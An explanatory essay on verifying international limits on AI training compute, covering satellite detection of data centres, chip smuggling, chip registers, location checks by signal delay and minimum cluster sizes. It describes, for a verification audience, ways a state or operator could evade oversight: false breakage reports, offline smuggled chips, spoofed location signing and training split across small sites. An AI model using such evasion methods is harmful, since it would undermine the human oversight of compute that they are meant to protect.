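A search for unenrolled chips can start with satellite images, because an analyst can buy them without asking the operator or its government. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines what ordinary commercial images can show. At a resolution of 50 centimetres, an analyst can often recognise a large data centre by surrounding equipment such as substations, rows of backup generators, and cooling units with large fans. The study concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. On the figures above, 50 megawatts would supply about 33,000 H100s.

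The images worked well for checking claims about known sites. In April 2025, the construction company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel appears to have neared completion only in August, though Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". At Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, photographs from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had permits for 15.

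Estimating capacity was harder. The research group Epoch AI used visible cooling equipment to estimate the power capacity of Colossus at about 200 to 500 megawatts, a range that includes the published figure of 300. The difference between the low and high estimates would power about 196,000 H100s, roughly as many GPUs as xAI has at the site. The local electricity company gave much more precise figures, announcing that 150 megawatts were already connected and 150 more would follow.

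The hardest sites to find are those that nobody has mentioned, and the Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary images poorly suited to finding them. An image of the Ajman site from May 2024, five months before Khazna announced the project, shows two fenced construction yards and some storage units, which could have become almost any kind of development. A finished data hall can resemble a warehouse, and some designs have no distinctive cooling equipment outside. A small data centre can fit inside an existing commercial or industrial building.

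Heat is harder to hide than equipment, because almost all the electricity a chip uses ends up as heat. HotSat-2, a thermal satellite launched in March 2026, can distinguish details of about 3.5 metres, which should be enough to make out warm roofs and cooling units. The Federation of American Scientists leaves this method to future research. Thermal images would probably work best alongside other evidence, since factories also have warm roofs.

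Electricity companies could also notice a hidden site. A cluster of 5,000 H100s would draw about 7.7 megawatts, roughly as much as 6,000 American homes. A private operator might struggle to explain a grid connection that large, but a state could put the chips in a steelworks that already uses far more power, generate the electricity on site, or order the electricity company to keep quiet.

Whistleblowers and interviews can reveal hidden work at known sites. They can also reveal unknown sites, since a secret data centre needs electricians, builders and suppliers who might talk. Scher and Thiergart note that both methods can also cover chip production.

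*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft agreement, written at MIRI, under which intelligence agencies and police in the member countries would search for chips by combining supply-chain records, mandatory reports, electricity use, public information and whistleblowers. It also provides for challenge inspections, in which inspectors demand access to a suspicious site that another member hasn't declared. Inspections matter because most of the signs, such as a warm warehouse with a new substation, are ambiguous until someone looks inside.

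### Evidence from chip smuggling

American export controls test in practice whether chips can escape official records, because smugglers have strong reasons to move restricted chips into China unnoticed. On 3 December 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed computers with NVIDIA chips were being smuggled (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that NVIDIA had complied with the controls.

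According to the Associated Press' *Jensen Huang concedes that Nvidia chips have been smuggled*, Huang blamed a complicated supply chain in which the chips reach China through "our customers' customers' customer". Tracking fails in such a chain because a manufacturer may know its buyer but not who owns the server two sales later.

NVIDIA tried to inspect its shipments to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's CEO, said that servers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months before anyone installs them, and that NVIDIA got the impression Megaspeed didn't want it to look in all the boxes. NVIDIA then stopped selling to the company. Huang said NVIDIA had found no evidence that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department is investigating.

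A boxed server is difficult for every method in this field because it draws no power, produces no counter readings and runs no jobs to declare. An inspector who can't open the box has to rely on the label. Refusing further sales doesn't recover the servers already delivered.

Estimates of the total are very uncertain. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The lower figure is enough for two clusters of 5,000 chips and the median is enough for 28, though nothing suggests that a single buyer has them all. The estimate covers only 2024, and chips last for several years, so the stock of chips outside official records could be larger.

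### Tracking chips or finding buildings

Scher and Thiergart argue that a verifier should concentrate on tracking chips. They expect that a state that already has the chips could hide each cluster of 5,000, because such clusters don't look particularly distinctive. Some new chips need liquid cooling, which might reveal them, but an operator could choose air-cooled chips instead. Distributed training makes detection harder because it splits the work on one model across several sites, none of which has to be large.

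By contrast, only a few companies can manufacture advanced chips, so a verifier could count them at the factory and would have far fewer places to watch. Chips are also closer to what the rules are about, because a data hall can't train a model without them, and a few thousand can train one in any building with enough power and cooling.

The argument for tracking is strongest for chips that haven't been made yet. Chips already in use have to be found first, which means looking for the buildings that house them. Detecting sites by satellite also avoids a register's reliance on honest reports from manufacturers, dealers and operators. A state that secretly made its own chips would leave them out of the register.

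Most data centres take between 18 and 30 months from concept to operation, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Satellite images are most informative during construction, when they may show how many rows of racks the builders are preparing for. A verifier that watches large building projects could therefore get months of warning about a big site, but probably none about a small cluster in an existing factory. Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both chips and data centres, though they expect chip tracking to be more reliable.

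### A register from factory to disposal

A chip register would record where every AI chip is, from the day it leaves the factory until somebody destroys it. Each stage offers an opportunity to lose a chip:

| Stage | Entry in the register | How a chip could disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Factory | Serial number and public key of each working chip | Factory reports good chips as defective |
| Server assembly | Which server contains which chips | Boards go missing between two companies |
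| Sale and shipping | Buyer, destination and date | Dealer resells them without reporting it |
| Installation | Building and rack, confirmed on site | Servers stay in boxes that nobody opens |
| Repair or move | Old and new location | Operator reports a working chip as broken |
| Disposal | Destruction in front of a witness | Scrap dealer sells the chips on |

The verifier can balance the register in the same way that nuclear inspectors balance their plutonium accounts:

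chips expected = last count + arrivals − departures − chips destroyed

If a country had 100,000 chips at the last count, received 20,000, exported 3,000 and destroyed 2,000, inspectors should find 115,000. If they find 114,400, then 600 are missing. If the missing chips are H100s running at an MFU of 40%, they could perform about 7.5 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, three-quarters of the European threshold.

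The comparison with plutonium works better for chips than for computation, because chips can be counted exactly, barring mistakes. The difficulty is that entries can be false. If an operator with 100,000 chips falsely reported 3% of them as broken in a year, and nobody watched them being destroyed, it could build a hidden cluster of 3,000 chips while the register still balanced.

A register that starts today also misses all chips sold earlier. Scher and Thiergart therefore urged governments in 2024 to start tracking existing chips, including resales of H100s. They also suggested tax incentives or cheap infrastructure to persuade universities and small companies to move their chips into large data centres, so that a verifier would have fewer sites to inspect. They advised against putting AI data centres in sensitive military facilities, because inspectors would find it very hard to get in.

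### Checking location by signal delay

Between inspections, a chip could help to confirm its own location. A server at a known place sends it a nonce and measures how long the signed answer takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

maximum distance = 200 km per ms × round-trip time / 2

If a server in Singapore gets an answer from a chip after 8 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 800 kilometres away. It can't be in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, because an answer from there would take at least 38 milliseconds. With several servers, the verifier can draw a circle around each one, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

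Network detours and the time needed for signing delay the answer and make the circles larger. An operator can add delay but can't make the signal travel faster, so it can make a chip appear further from a server but not closer. The method is therefore good for confirming that a chip is in a permitted region but bad for finding its exact address. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News. A signal makes the round trip over that distance in about a third of a millisecond, and the method could not distinguish between two data centres in neighbouring suburbs.

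Scher and Thiergart point out that anyone who extracted the chip's private key could fake its location, for instance by leaving a small computer in Singapore to sign the answers while the chip worked elsewhere. They estimate that adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing hardware would take one to three years. For new chips with stronger security, they expect two to five years, including the time for those chips to replace most of the old ones.

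NVIDIA's November 2026 requirement that cloud companies outside the United States use Fleet Intelligence is the largest plan of this kind so far. NVIDIA wants the software to support audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American export-control agency, but it's unclear how the software locates a chip. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it uses server telemetry and signal delay, but TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that NVIDIA hasn't specified how the audits will check where a chip is.

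The requirement should make it harder for a cloud company to resell enrolled chips unnoticed, because the chips would stop reporting or report from the wrong place. It does much less about chips that reach a smuggler through a dealer and are never enrolled. NVIDIA still relies on visiting customers after delivery to check on these chips, and that kind of check had problems at Megaspeed.

Congress is considering a broader rule, the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification on advanced chips and has support from both parties, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). If the check were built into the chip, smuggled chips would have it too. But a chip would have to be connected to a network to report its location, and a smuggler could keep it offline. The register would then show that the chip had stopped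 reporting, but not where it was.

As TecnoAndroid points out, a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. A chip's owner could keep it in the building where it is supposed to be and still rent it to a banned customer. Detecting this requires the job declarations and re-execution that enrolled hardware makes possible.

### How small a cluster the verifier has to cover

A verifier can't visit every room with a GPU, so any scheme needs a minimum cluster size below which the verifier doesn't check. The table shows how long clusters of H100s would take to reach three compute totals in 16-bit arithmetic at an MFU of 40%. The power figures use 1.53 kilowatts per GPU, as before.

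| H100s | Power | Time to 10²² | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 24 kW | 18 days | 5 years | 50 years |
| 167 | 0.26 MW | 42 hours | 6 months | 4.8 years |
| 1,000 | 1.5 MW | 7 hours | 29 days | 10 months |
| 5,000 | 7.7 MW | 84 minutes | 6 days | 2 months |
| 33,000 | 50 MW | 13 minutes | 21 hours | 9 days |

A rule against unreported training runs of 10²⁵ operations would have to cover clusters as small as 1,000 H100s, because an operator who can wait ten months could complete such a run on one. Such a cluster is about a thirtieth of the smallest size the satellite study focuses on.

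Distributed training further lowers the minimum cluster size that a verifier has to look for, because an operator can combine several small clusters. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a training run that needs 100,000 H100s is split between 20 data centres with 5,000 each. A verifier that ignored every site below 10,000 chips would miss all 20. Scher and Thiergart think a state that wanted to break an agreement could easily afford the split, even if it made the run 30% more expensive.

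Their evidence for this dates from 2024 and is mixed. Google had trained its Gemini models across several data centres, but over its own very fast network. Academic groups had trained small models over much slower connections by exchanging updates less often. Later work on compressed updates, such as the work behind Covenant-72B, supports their expectation that the method would improve. How well it would work for training a frontier model across 20 secret sites is unknown, and the traffic between the sites might attract attention.

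Better algorithms also lower the minimum every year. Scher and Thiergart use an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about three annually, so a model that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 would take about 1,000 in 2024. They hope that monitoring the world's 50 largest data centres might be enough, but think a verifier will more likely have to monitor far more.

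The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would set very low limits. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more than 16 H100s (which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025), or the equivalent in other chips, in one place.

The table shows that this limit fits the ban better than the approval rule. Sixteen H100s would need five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, or about half that in an 8-bit format, and by then their owner would probably prefer newer chips. But they would pass 10²² in less than three weeks. Someone with a legal number of chips could therefore carry out a run that needed approval on unmonitored hardware, and detecting it would require other evidence.

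Such a low limit would also force many universities and small companies to move their chips into monitored facilities or give some up. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to those facilities until manufacturers could supply chips with tamper-resistant monitoring. Scher and Thiergart warn that if operators learned to train large models on pooled gaming GPUs, a verifier might even have to monitor consumer hardware, with serious consequences for privacy. They expect whistleblowers or intelligence agencies to notice most attempts to assemble enough gaming GPUs for this.

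Scher and colleagues accept these drawbacks because they consider the premature development of superintelligence an extinction risk. They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist today. A government mainly worried about the largest models would have little reason to accept the same drawbacks.

Enforcing the 16-chip limit would depend almost entirely on the register. Two servers drawing 24 kilowatts fit in a cupboard, and neither satellite images nor electricity company records would reveal them. The median smuggling estimate for 2024, 140,000 chips, would be enough for 8,750 groups of 16. An operator could also divide 4,000 unregistered H100s among 250 addresses, each within the limit, and try to train one model on all of them. Exchanging updates between so many small sites would slow training, but Scher and Thiergart's 30% figure is an illustration for sites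 with 5,000 chips each, not a measurement.
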